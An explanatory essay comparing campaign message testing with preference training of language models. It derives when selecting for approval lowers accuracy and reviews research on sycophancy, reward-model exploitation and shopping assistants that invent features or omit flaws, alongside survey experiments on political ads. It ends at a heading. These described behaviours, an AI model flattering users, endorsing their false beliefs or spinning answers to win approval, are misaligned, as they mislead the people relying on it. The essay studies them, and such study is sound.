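# What political message testing shows about training language models on audience approval

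## How campaigns test messages and how language models learn from approval

In message testing, political campaigns show draft messages to samples of people and keep the drafts that get the best measured reaction. They test television advertisements, fundraising emails and even single phrases this way. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use a related procedure. They have a model write several answers to the same question, record which answers people like, and train the model to write more of that kind. Both procedures use people's reactions as feedback. Feedback that records how people react to a message, without checking whether the message is true, measures audience approval.

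Voters and chatbot users can both approve of false claims. The long experience of campaigns and recent experiments with models offer evidence on how often selecting messages for approval favours false or slanted ones. But "testing" and "training" each cover several methods, which measure quite different things.

### How campaigns test messages

In a focus group, a moderator discusses draft messages with up to a dozen or so people. The campaign learns which words people repeat, what they misunderstand and why a line annoys them. It can't use the results to estimate how an electorate would react, because there are so few participants and they hear one another's answers.

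A dial test records an audience's reaction as a number. JMU's *Dialed in* (2016), a profile of the James Madison University communication scholar Dan Schill, describes groups of undecided voters who turn hand-held dials from 1 to 100 while watching a speech or debate. Researchers track the average second by second, so they can find the sentence at which it rises or falls. It is less clear what the number means. Some online versions tell viewers to move a slider one way if an ad makes them feel good or if they agree with the speaker, so the reading doesn't distinguish pleasure from agreement.

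Message-testing surveys reach more people. They typically involve interviews with a random sample of 400 to 1,500 voters, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), which distinguishes them from "push polls", mass advocacy calls disguised as research. The interviewer presents statements about the candidates and asks for a reaction to each. In 2009, researchers supported by the University of Virginia Center for Politics compared three styles of question in an internet survey of 2,500 people. Respondents were asked whether knowing a fact made them "more likely or less likely" to vote for the candidate, how convincing the statement was, or how believable and how important it was. Pollsters can also put two messages side by side and ask which is better.

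All these questions rely on people's reports about themselves. A respondent who answers "more likely" is guessing what will influence a future vote, or perhaps just signalling which side they are on. Some surveys therefore ask for vote intention twice, before and after the messages. *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* examines the forecasts from this format in 39 polls from 20 state and local elections on tobacco controls. But the second question comes after a whole series of messages, so pollsters can't tell which of them changed a respondent's answer.

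An A/B test measures what people do rather than what they report. The campaign draws a random group from its mailing list, sends different drafts to different parts of the group, counts the clicks or donations, and sends the winner to everyone else. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign often tried as many as 18 variations of an email, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012). The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. A losing line, "Thankful every day", was forecast to raise $545,000, according to the Harvard Gazette. The trade publication MarketingSherpa (2013) reports that the team ran these tests nearly every day for months, testing the message first and then the subject line. Staff routinely bet on the results and did badly, which is a large part of the case for testing. Toby Fallsgraff, the campaign's email director, said at a conference covered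 by MediaPost that "we let our supporters design the program". An A/B test counts donations exactly, but it doesn't show why donors gave or what they came to believe.

Campaigns run randomized survey experiments to find out whether a message changes minds. A testing firm randomly assigns some people to watch an ad and others to watch something unrelated, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. It then asks everyone how likely they are to vote for the candidate. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' answers estimates the ad's persuasive effect, which is usually small, often a percentage point or two. Respondents don't have to judge whether the ad persuaded them. But the firm normally asks within minutes of showing the ad, and a false claim that people believe moves the result just as a true one would.

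### How a language model learns from approval

A language model is first trained to predict text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an untuned model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then drifts into an executive order, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe in detail.

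Suppose a user writes to a language model, "My cousin is opening a restaurant, and I want to put $20,000 of my savings into it. I'm sure it will succeed. What do you think?"

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to imitate chosen example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. After this training, the model responds to the restaurant question with something that looks like an answer.

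Preference training comes next. It trains the model further on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. The model writes four to nine drafts of an answer to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. If there are four, draft A might congratulate the user and list reasons for confidence, draft B might warn that the money could be lost and suggest asking for the accounts, draft C might decline to discuss investments, and draft D might ramble. Ranking these four yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and ranking nine would yield 36. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

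From these pairs the researchers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the feedback signal. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other. If draft A scores a and draft B scores b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no particular score means that an answer is true or good enough. A high score means that people like these contractors would probably pick the answer. Even this prediction is rough, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and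 reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its fine-tuned version. If contractors tended to rank answers like draft A above answers like draft B across thousands of prompts, the updated model will open with congratulations more often. It may do the same for a user who wants to leave a job to become a musician, a case no contractor ranked. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

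Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without changing the language model. The system writes n candidate messages and sends the one that scores highest. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using this method at the chatbot company Chai. The reward model was trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply, and the system picked the best of four. The Obama team did something similar with its 18 emails, but used a test audience instead of a prediction.

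Developers now train models only partly on approval. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer, determines the reward, and notes that reinforcement learning uses a growing share of computing power. According to Lambert, preference training largely governs style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Personal advice, political argument and comments on a user's own work mostly depend on preference training, since no program can mark them right or wrong.

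### The feedback signals compared

Advertising has already combined the two procedures. Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several wordings of the same ad, keeping the picture and target audience unchanged. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned the records of those tests into pairs, counted the wording with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then used the reward model to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites ad text. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, those using AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those using a model trained only to imitate curated ads. Advertisers usually want purchases, but these are too rare to give a clean signal, so clicks serve as a proxy for them, apart from any question of whether the ads are true.

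Developers have also tried most of the other signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far conversations with 19 models moved people's views on 707 political issues, and trained some of the models to persuade. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built shopping assistants and collected hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator gave a verdict only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. In their main experiments, another language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

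| Feedback signal | Campaign example | Model example | Could the evaluator notice a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or donation | A/B tests of fundraising emails | Ad text that earns clicks (Jiang and colleagues) | Rarely. People act on a line or two, and a reader who spots a falsehood looks the same in the data as one who is bored. |
| Rating | Dial tests; "how convincing" questions | Hearts on an assistant's replies (Han and colleagues) | Only from prior knowledge. Even a question about believability records what seems true. |
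| Choice between two messages | Surveys that ask which message is better | Contractors' rankings of drafts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Sometimes, if the drafts contradict each other or the rater has the facts at hand. |
| Measured change of opinion | Randomized survey experiments | Shifts in political views after a conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Rarely. A claim that people believe raises the score whether or not it is true. |
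| Continued use | Unsubscribe rates on a mailing list | Whether the user keeps talking (Irvine and colleagues) | Late, if at all, and the data do not tie a departure to a particular claim. |
| Judgement after the outcome is known | No routine test; a re-election vote comes nearest | Verdicts after a purchase (Liang and colleagues) | Yes, where the outcome exposes the claim. |

The entries in the last column depend on the task as well as the signal. When InstructGPT had to work from a text that the contractor could also read, as in summarizing, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations as well as rankings, so the difference can't be attributed to the rankings alone. Still, it fits the idea that people's choices reward accuracy when it is easy to check. The people ranking drafts for the restaurant question can't check accuracy this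 way, because they haven't seen the cousin's accounts.

Continued use is perhaps the least sensitive of the six to dissatisfaction, because people put up with a good deal before they leave. The Obama campaign found that most people stayed on its list however many emails they received, though Fallsgraff conceded that the volume at least mildly irritated some of them.

### Sycophancy and spin

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower, measurable definition, based on how strongly, on average, a model's answers endorse a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. Errors the model would make whatever the user believed do not count,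 which separates sycophancy from ignorance. The wider definition also covers excessive praise and reluctance to push back, which may not involve a false statement.

Spin means presenting matters selectively or misleadingly to win an audience over, with or without a false statement. A mayor's leaflet might say, "Since 2022 we have opened three new clinics. Every one of them takes walk-in patients." Both sentences could be true even if the city had closed five older clinics in the same years. Readers would conclude that care had become easier to get, and a fact-checker who checked each sentence separately would find no error. Liang and colleagues observed something similar in shopping assistants, which invented good features and also began "omitting or downplaying bad aspects" of a product. A count of false statements would miss the omissions. AAPOR asks whether a message test contains "false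 or misleading statements", and "misleading" can apply to true statements like those in the leaflet.

Sycophancy starts from what the user already thinks, whereas spin starts from what the speaker wants the audience to conclude, but one message can do both. Draft A in the restaurant example affirms the user's confidence, and it could do that by listing true points about the cousin's experience and the location.

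### How an assistant differs from a campaign

A campaign has chosen its side before it tests any messages. As the testing company Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, "Testing can't tell you what to believe in". Voters know that the message comes from an interested party, and a rival has good reason to expose any false claim in it. An assistant has no declared side and usually no opponent. It answers one person at a time, in private, and its users have what Han and colleagues call "diverse goals, contexts, and values". One user may want help with an argument, while another wants to know what is wrong with it. An assistant under pressure to win approval can affirm opposite views to different people, which a campaign could hardly do in a television ad. The campaign record is therefore better evidence about spin than about sycophancy.

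User approval carries some information about the quality of an assistant's answer, because the person who reacts is normally the person the answer should serve. A user whose program now runs, for example, has good reason to give a thumbs up. A campaign ad, by contrast, serves a client and targets the voters who watch it. Developers of assistants also use measures other than user approval. Han and colleagues trained on expert annotators' helpfulness and safety scores alongside users' heart reactions. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. AdLlama is closer to the campaign case, since it writes for advertisers and learns from the people they want to reach.

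The largest difference is that campaign tests choose among drafts, while preference training changes the model that produces them. The Obama campaign had about 20 email writers, and its tests could only choose among drafts that those writers had been willing to produce. The team's findings also stopped working over time. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that mild profanity drew clicks until the novelty faded, and the staff then had to test again. Preference training makes whatever the raters rewarded more probable in every later answer, even on subjects they never saw, and the effect lasts until someone trains it out. Best-of-n selection resembles campaign testing as long as the model is left unchanged, as it was at Chai. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they then trained the model on the winners, so each round of selection began with drafts that the previous round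 had already shifted.

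## When selecting for approval lowers accuracy

That shift will make the model more accurate if raters mostly prefer accurate answers, but it may make the model less accurate if they prefer something else. The condition that separates the two cases has a short derivation.

### The covariance condition

Take a single prompt. Before preference training, the model writes draft i with probability p(i). The draft has an approval score r(i), which comes from a reward model, and an accuracy a(i), which is 1 if the draft is accurate and 0 if it isn't. Training trades approval against the penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a weight β. The best compromise between approval and penalty gives draft i the new probability

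q(i) = p(i) × exp(r(i)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β means a heavy penalty and weak optimization. Suppose two drafts of the restaurant answer start out equally likely and the congratulatory one scores a point higher. Training makes it 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1.

Now strengthen the optimization slightly, by raising 1/β. Each draft gains or loses probability at the rate q(i) × (r(i) − r̄), where r̄ is the average approval score at that point in training. To get the effect on average accuracy, multiply each draft's rate by its accuracy and add them up:

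rate of change of average accuracy = Σ q(i) × (r(i) − r̄) × a(i) = Cov(a, r)

The sum is the covariance of accuracy and approval. It is positive when more accurate drafts tend to get more approval, so accuracy falls only when less accurate drafts tend to get more. Shapira and colleagues prove the same result for any bounded property of a draft, so a(i) could also stand for length, politeness or one-sidedness.

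The covariance can be negative even if no rater likes falsehood. Raters may like exact figures, and the model may get its facts wrong more often when it gives them. The relevant covariance is across the drafts this model writes for a single prompt. If hard questions get both worse answers and lower ratings than easy ones, that correlation doesn't affect selection, because training chooses among answers to the same question. The condition also depends on how accuracy is measured. Both sentences in the mayor's leaflet about new clinics would count as accurate, so selection could favour leaflets like it indefinitely without lowering a(i). To detect spin, a(i) would have to measure what readers come to believe.

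### What an approval advantage does to a 5% error rate

Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are inaccurate, so the odds of an inaccurate draft are 5 to 95. If every inaccurate draft scores d points more than every accurate one, training multiplies these odds by exp(d/β). A multiplier of 1.3 raises the odds to 6.5 to 95, which means 6.4% of drafts are inaccurate.

| Training multiplies the odds of an inaccurate draft by | Inaccurate share afterwards | How often raters prefer the inaccurate draft to an accurate one, if β is 1 |
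|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 6.4% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 95% |

The multiplier of 0.5 represents evaluators who catch some of the errors, such as contractors comparing a summary with its source. Training on their choices roughly halves the error rate, even though they pick the wrong draft a third of the time. The multiplier of 1.3 represents people who usually can't spot errors and who mildly prefer something that tends to accompany them, such as confidence or good news. Training on their choices raises the error rate from 5% to 6.4%, an increase so small that a fact-checker would need roughly 4,000 messages from before training and another 4,000 from after it to detect it with reasonable reliability.

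The multiplier of 20 could represent either an audience that nearly always prefers the false version or the same mild preference under stronger optimization. If an advantage multiplies the odds by 1.3 when β is 1, it multiplies them by 20 when the optimization is between eleven and twelve times as strong. A developer who looked only at the raters' choices, which split 57% to 43%, would find nothing alarming.

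Accuracy also falls faster as the share of inaccurate drafts rises toward half. With two classes of draft, the covariance is the inaccurate share times the accurate share times the approval gap. The product of the shares is 0.0475 at a 5% error rate and 0.25 at 50%, so the same gap lowers accuracy about five times as fast when half the drafts are wrong. A check early in training may therefore understate how much further training will lower accuracy.

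Best-of-n selection can lower accuracy only so far, because it chooses among drafts from the unchanged model. Even if every inaccurate draft outscored every accurate one, the best of four would be inaccurate only 19% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four is inaccurate. For the best of 18, the number of emails in the Obama campaign's larger tests, the figure is 60%. Training has no such limit, as long as the original model sometimes writes inaccurate drafts.

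### The theorems on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy. In the simplest case, they code a reply as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

Their opening theorem gives the total effect of training, whereas the condition above gives the rate of change at one moment. The rise in endorsement equals the covariance of endorsement and exp(r/β) in the starting model, divided by Z. This is exact for any strength of optimization, provided that training reaches the best compromise. Endorsement therefore rises on a prompt if and only if exp(r/β) is higher on average among endorsing replies than among corrections.

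The exponential in that comparison gives extra weight to very high scores, so the result can differ from a comparison of average approval. An example in their appendix shows that the direction can reverse as optimization gets stronger. In a version with the roles swapped and the 5% error rate from above, all accurate drafts score 1, while 99% of inaccurate drafts score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Accurate drafts therefore have much higher approval on average. At a β of 2, the inaccurate share falls from 5% to 3.4%, so gentle training on this signal would look like a success. But the share rises to 4.6% at a β of 1 and to 61% at 0.5, where nearly all the inaccurate drafts are the rare ones that score 5.

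If optimization is weak enough, the average scores do determine whether sycophancy rises. By another theorem, if the covariance between endorsement and approval in the starting model, averaged over prompts, is positive, then sycophancy rises at every optimization strength up to some unspecified limit. For best-of-n selection, the change in sycophancy equals n times the covariance of endorsement with a power of the draft's rank, so a draft that wins narrowly counts as much as one that wins by a wide margin.

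The next two theorems relate the reward to raters' preferences. For an endorsing reply and a correction drawn at random, how often raters would prefer the endorsing reply can be expressed as log-odds, which are zero for an even split and positive if endorsement usually wins. The average log-odds over all such pairs equals the gap in average reward between endorsing and correcting replies, provided that people's preferences follow the formula the reward model uses. If they don't, Shapira and colleagues require the average log-odds to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's error. If its predicted win rates are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22, which corresponds to endorsement winning about 56% of the time.

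However, the share of comparisons that endorsement wins doesn't always predict whether training will make a model more sycophantic. Suppose 95% of endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so fawning that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose endorsement 57% of the time, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so very weak training makes the model less sycophantic. This exception covers only a narrow range of training strengths, because by the time 1/β reaches 0.05, training has removed enough of the fawning replies that endorsement is above its starting level.

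These results assume unlimited data from raters, a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and training that finds the exact optimum for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others, and the theorems do not account for this.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the predicted direction in an experiment. They used factual questions that earlier researchers had modified by adding a mistaken user opinion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to agree and 64 with an instruction to correct, then scored them with small public reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did on 30% to 40%. The agreeing replies may have scored well partly for their encouraging tone, since the instructions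 changed style as well as content. Even so, when the researchers ran best-of-n selection with a different language model, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted.

Sycophancy in this sense can rise while overall accuracy improves. The theorems cover only prompts that contain a false belief, and approval may well favour accurate answers on the many prompts where the user has no opinion. An evaluation that reports one accuracy figure for all prompts could therefore miss the rise in sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on endorsement that is just large enough to prevent this rise.

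### The winner's curse

The approval scores so far have been exact, but a campaign has only estimates, often from a few hundred people per message. The message with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly by chance, so its score tends to overstate its effect, an error known as the winner's curse.

Suppose the true effects of a campaign's drafts have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) estimated roughly this spread for advertisements in 2020 races below the presidential level. Suppose also that the test has a standard error of 1 point, and that one draft measures 2 points above average. The variance of the true effects is 0.25 and the variance of the error is 1, so real differences account for 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of the variance in the results. The best estimate of the draft's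 true lead is therefore a fifth of 2 points, or 0.4 points. A measured lead of 2 points would be ordinary, since the winner among 18 such drafts would on average measure about that far above the mean.

The calculation assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), using 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Adjusting the original results under one common assumption about the spread of true effects reduced their average error, measured against the repeats, by 12%. A version that adjusts extreme results less reduced the error by 21%, because some of the winners were exceptional. That version would put the 2-point lead at about 1 point instead of 0.4.

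*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes overstating the winner from picking the wrong message. In the test of 18 drafts, the winner measures 2.0 points above average but is really 0.4 above, while the best draft is really about 0.9 above. The campaign overstates its winner by 1.6 points and loses about 0.5 points by not running the best draft. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction corrects the overstatement but doesn't change the ranking, so the campaign still runs the wrong draft.

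Random error is unrelated to truth, so it doesn't favour false messages. If anything, it protects accuracy by weakening the selection. In this example the noise more than doubles the spread of the scores, so any advantage that false drafts have counts for less than half as much in the ranking. But the noise also exaggerates the estimate, so a manager who sees a misleading line test 2 points ahead may accept the risk of exposure for a gain that is really 0.4 points.

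Errors in a reward model are more dangerous than sampling errors in a message test. A campaign draws a new sample for each test, so a message that scored well by luck will probably do worse next time. A reward model scores the same answer the same way every time, so training can find a mistake in its scores and exploit it repeatedly. The effect of training on accuracy depends on the covariance between accuracy and the reward model's score. If the model overrates a certain kind of false answer, training will favour that kind even if the raters themselves would have rejected it.

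### Audiences that expect to be flattered

Voters may discount what candidates say because they know candidates want their votes. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, model this using "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty and bind nobody. Two candidates compete for the support of a representative voter. Each candidate either shares the voter's policy preferences or has a known kind of bias, and only that candidate knows which is true. Both announce at the same time whether they share the voter's preferences, and the voter then elects one of them.

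If candidates care only about winning and about policy, the voter learns nothing from their announcements. Every candidate wants to be elected and the voter prefers one who shares her views, so she knows that even a biased candidate has reason to claim to share them.

In Kartik and Van Weelden's model, talk can become informative once politicians also care about their reputation in office. Suppose voters want a tax rise only if the deficit is serious, but only the governor knows whether it is. Suppose also that biased politicians favour tax rises in milder cases too. A governor whose views voters don't know will avoid raising taxes, even when the deficit is serious, to look like someone who shares the voters' preferences. If this pandering is bad enough, voters are better off with a governor who openly likes taxes and has no such reputation to protect.

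In the resulting equilibrium, candidates who share the voter's views always say so. Biased candidates sometimes make the same claim and sometimes admit their bias. The voter therefore fully believes an admission of bias but only partly believes a claim to share her views. If half of all candidates share her views and half of the biased ones admit their bias, hearing the claim raises the probability that a candidate shares her views from 50% to 67%. This equilibrium exists only if reputation matters enough in office and candidates who share the voter's views are not too common. Even then, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything from the campaign.

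The model concerns statements about preferences, so it applies only loosely to factual claims. But it helps show what discounting can and can't do. If people ignored everything a campaign told them, neither true nor false claims would persuade anyone. Persuasive effect would then have zero covariance with accuracy, and message testing would pick winners at random. The small positive effects that campaigns measure in survey experiments are hard to reconcile with such complete discounting.

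Partial discounting is more plausible, but it protects accuracy less than one might hope. Suppose people halve the weight they give to every favourable claim, true or false. The approval gap between false and true drafts also halves, which has the same effect as doubling β, but false drafts still get more approval. A developer can cancel the discount by optimizing twice as hard. Selection can favour true drafts only if the audience discounts false claims more than true ones, which requires some way to tell them apart.

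Discounting also depends on knowing the speaker's motive. Someone asking a chatbot about a cousin's restaurant may not know that its training favoured answers people like. And some feedback signals don't depend on belief. A supporter may click on an alarming subject line without believing it, and the A/B test still records the click.

### Predictions

Researchers can check the covariance condition's prediction before training a model by scoring accurate and inaccurate messages with the feedback signal and seeing which kind scores higher. If false claims earn no more support than true ones in survey experiments, campaigns that select messages for persuasive effect should not become less accurate. A language model trained on the same signal could still become less accurate, but only if its drafts differ from the campaigns' drafts, for instance because its more persuasive drafts also contain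 more errors.

Where approval favours inaccurate messages, stronger optimization should generally lower accuracy more. A noisy test of a few drafts should lower it slightly, best-of-n selection with a precise score should lower it more, and long training against a reward model should lower it the most. If accuracy improves under light training and then collapses, that would suggest that rare false messages get very high scores. If strong optimization doesn't lower accuracy even though false drafts clearly get more approval, that would be evidence against the theory.

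The gap should shrink or reverse if raters can check the replies. The same model, trained on the same prompts, should be more accurate if its raters can see the source text or learn how the advice turned out. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person may believe the misconception in it. If so, training on users' hearts and thumbs should make a model more sycophantic than training on rankings by independent contractors.

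Telling people that a message comes from an interested party should reduce its effect, but false claims may still do no worse than true ones. If voters reason at all like the one in Kartik and Van Weelden's model, they should find a candidate who admits an unpopular view more credible than one who professes a popular view.

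## Survey experiments on what persuades voters and whether false claims cost support

Testing the covariance condition on real campaigns would require a large set of campaign messages, with a measured persuasive effect and a judgement of accuracy for each. Political scientists have collected the messages and measured their effects, but they haven't judged their accuracy. Most of what they know about how voters react to false claims comes from separate experiments, in which researchers correct a false claim and test whether participants' political sympathies change.

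### The Swayable archive

The largest archive of campaign tests comes from Swayable, which sells randomized survey experiments to campaigns. Hewitt and colleagues analysed all 146 experiments on candidate advertising that the company ran during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments tested 617 video ads from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 people. Complete archives are rare because campaigns can withhold failures, which are embarrassing, and successes, which opponents could copy. Swayable's contracts allowed it to share the data whatever the results. Its clients in the archive were all Democratic or otherwise left-leaning, so every ad either promoted a Democrat or attacked a Republican.

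A client uploaded several videos and chose an audience, such as voters in one state. Swayable recruited people online and asked them to rate how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. They got similar results when they counted only which side of the midpoint each answer fell on. A meta-analysis then separated real differences between ads from those due to sampling error.

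| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects on vote choice | Average effect on favourability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2020, races below the presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2020, presidential race | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

When choosing among ads, the spread of their true effects matters more than the average, because a test can help only if some ads are better than others. The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, but its table gives 1.42, and *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the text to 1.4. For the lesser races of 2020, the 95% interval for the spread runs from 0 to 0.85, so the effects of those ads may have hardly differed.

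On average the spread is about half the size of the effect, so it is not unusual for an ad to be 50% more persuasive than its rivals. But these effects were measured in surveys, on people who had just watched the ad, and Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the effects on real votes are roughly a hundred times smaller. In their advice to campaigns, they assume that the effects of strong and weak ads shrink in the same proportion, which as far as they know nobody has tested.

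Even these small differences justify paying for testing. In simulations with a baseline cost of $200 in advertising per vote gained, Hewitt and colleagues find that a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. Ad testing is also spreading. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 House races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of 36 in 2022. If selecting ads for measured persuasion favours misleading ones, many competitive races are now exposed to that bias.

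### What the coders recorded

If general rules predicted which ads persuade, campaigns could follow them instead of testing ads. Hewitt and colleagues drew possible rules from academic research and the hunches of campaign staff. Research assistants coded the features of each ad, with three people rating each ad from 2018 and two rating each ad from 2020. The team then checked whether ads with a given feature had larger effects.

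The coders recorded 30 features, including whether an ad was positive or drew a contrast between candidates, whether it tried to provoke anger or enthusiasm, and who delivered the message. They also rated production quality and "pushiness", meaning how bluntly the ad told viewers what to think, although two coders often disagreed about how pushy an ad was.

Almost no ad feature worked consistently across elections. Of 39 comparisons across sets of elections, only one showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction in every set. Pushier ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but not for vote choice. Together, the main features explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the errata, and none of it in one set of elections. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

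Accuracy was not one of the 30 features. The coders noted whether an ad stated facts about a candidate or a policy, how specific the facts were, whether they were new and whether the ad cited a source. But an ad can cite a source for a specific new claim that is false, or for one that is true but misleading, like the mayor's count of newly opened clinics. The largest archive of campaign experiments therefore can't show whether testing selects for false claims.

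Someone could still fact-check the 617 ads, but the result might not be decisive. Suppose 5% of them, or 31 ads, were inaccurate. If each ad's measured effect has a standard error of 1 point and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.6 points or more between accurate and inaccurate ads, which is larger than the typical difference between one ad and the average. It would probably miss a 0.3-point advantage for inaccurate ads, which would still be useful to a campaign.

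The archive also contains only finished videos, which campaigns had approved and paid to produce. Staff may have removed the worst falsehoods before Swayable saw the ads. Even a careful fact-check of these ads would therefore be weak evidence of how selection would affect drafts from a less inhibited writer, which a language model may be.

### An earlier test with one design

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments testing 49 presidential campaign ads on 34,000 people. They ran the experiments in 29 separate weeks from March to November 2016, using the same design each time and nationally representative samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people from the polling company YouGov. Each week they chose the ads that were attracting the most money and news coverage, and the comparison group watched an ad for car insurance.

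The average ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both figures are close to those for the 2020 presidential race in the Swayable archive. Effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, for attack and promotional ads, and in battleground states and elsewhere.

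Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no clear evidence that some ads worked better than others, whereas Hewitt and colleagues did. The two results are compatible because the 2016 study could not have detected a spread of 0.3 points between ads. Even after pooling all its experiments, it had a standard error of 0.7 points on the average effect on vote choice. A campaign that tests a few ads on 1,000 people has the same problem, and much of the difference it measures between ads will be noise.

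That noise can be mistaken for a real effect. According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the largest positive effect in any week of the 2016 study was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, nearly nine times the average. If researchers had published only the few weeks with statistically significant results, theorists could have explained those results by the content of those particular ads. A consultant who learns from past winners risks making the same mistake.

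Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, addresses a different worry, that an ad shown minutes before a survey question only briefly brings something to mind. He draws on a wider set of online experiments, which also covered policy issues, and concludes that the experiments measure lasting changes in attitude. If so, selecting messages by these results would favour ones that change what people think for some time, whether or not the change is warranted.

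### Practitioners' forecasts

Obama campaign staff usually lost when they bet on the results of their email tests. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) shows that other practitioners also predict poorly. The researchers measured the persuasive effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked more than 1,500 political practitioners to predict which messages had worked. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped. Members of the public did about as badly, after the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how much messages persuade.

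Forecasters did somewhat better in another study. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, researchers asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how seven messages promoting masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. Because the study tested only seven messages, it is weak evidence against a result based on 172 messages.

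Because political consultants are poor at predicting which ads will persuade voters, a consultant who stretches the truth to win votes is mostly guessing, and may be giving up accuracy without gaining votes. Consultants probably also can't tell why one ad beat another. If an ad came out ahead because viewers drew a false conclusion from it, the campaign would see only the higher number, and could run a deceptive ad without anyone on the staff intending to deceive.

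### Messages that people call persuasive

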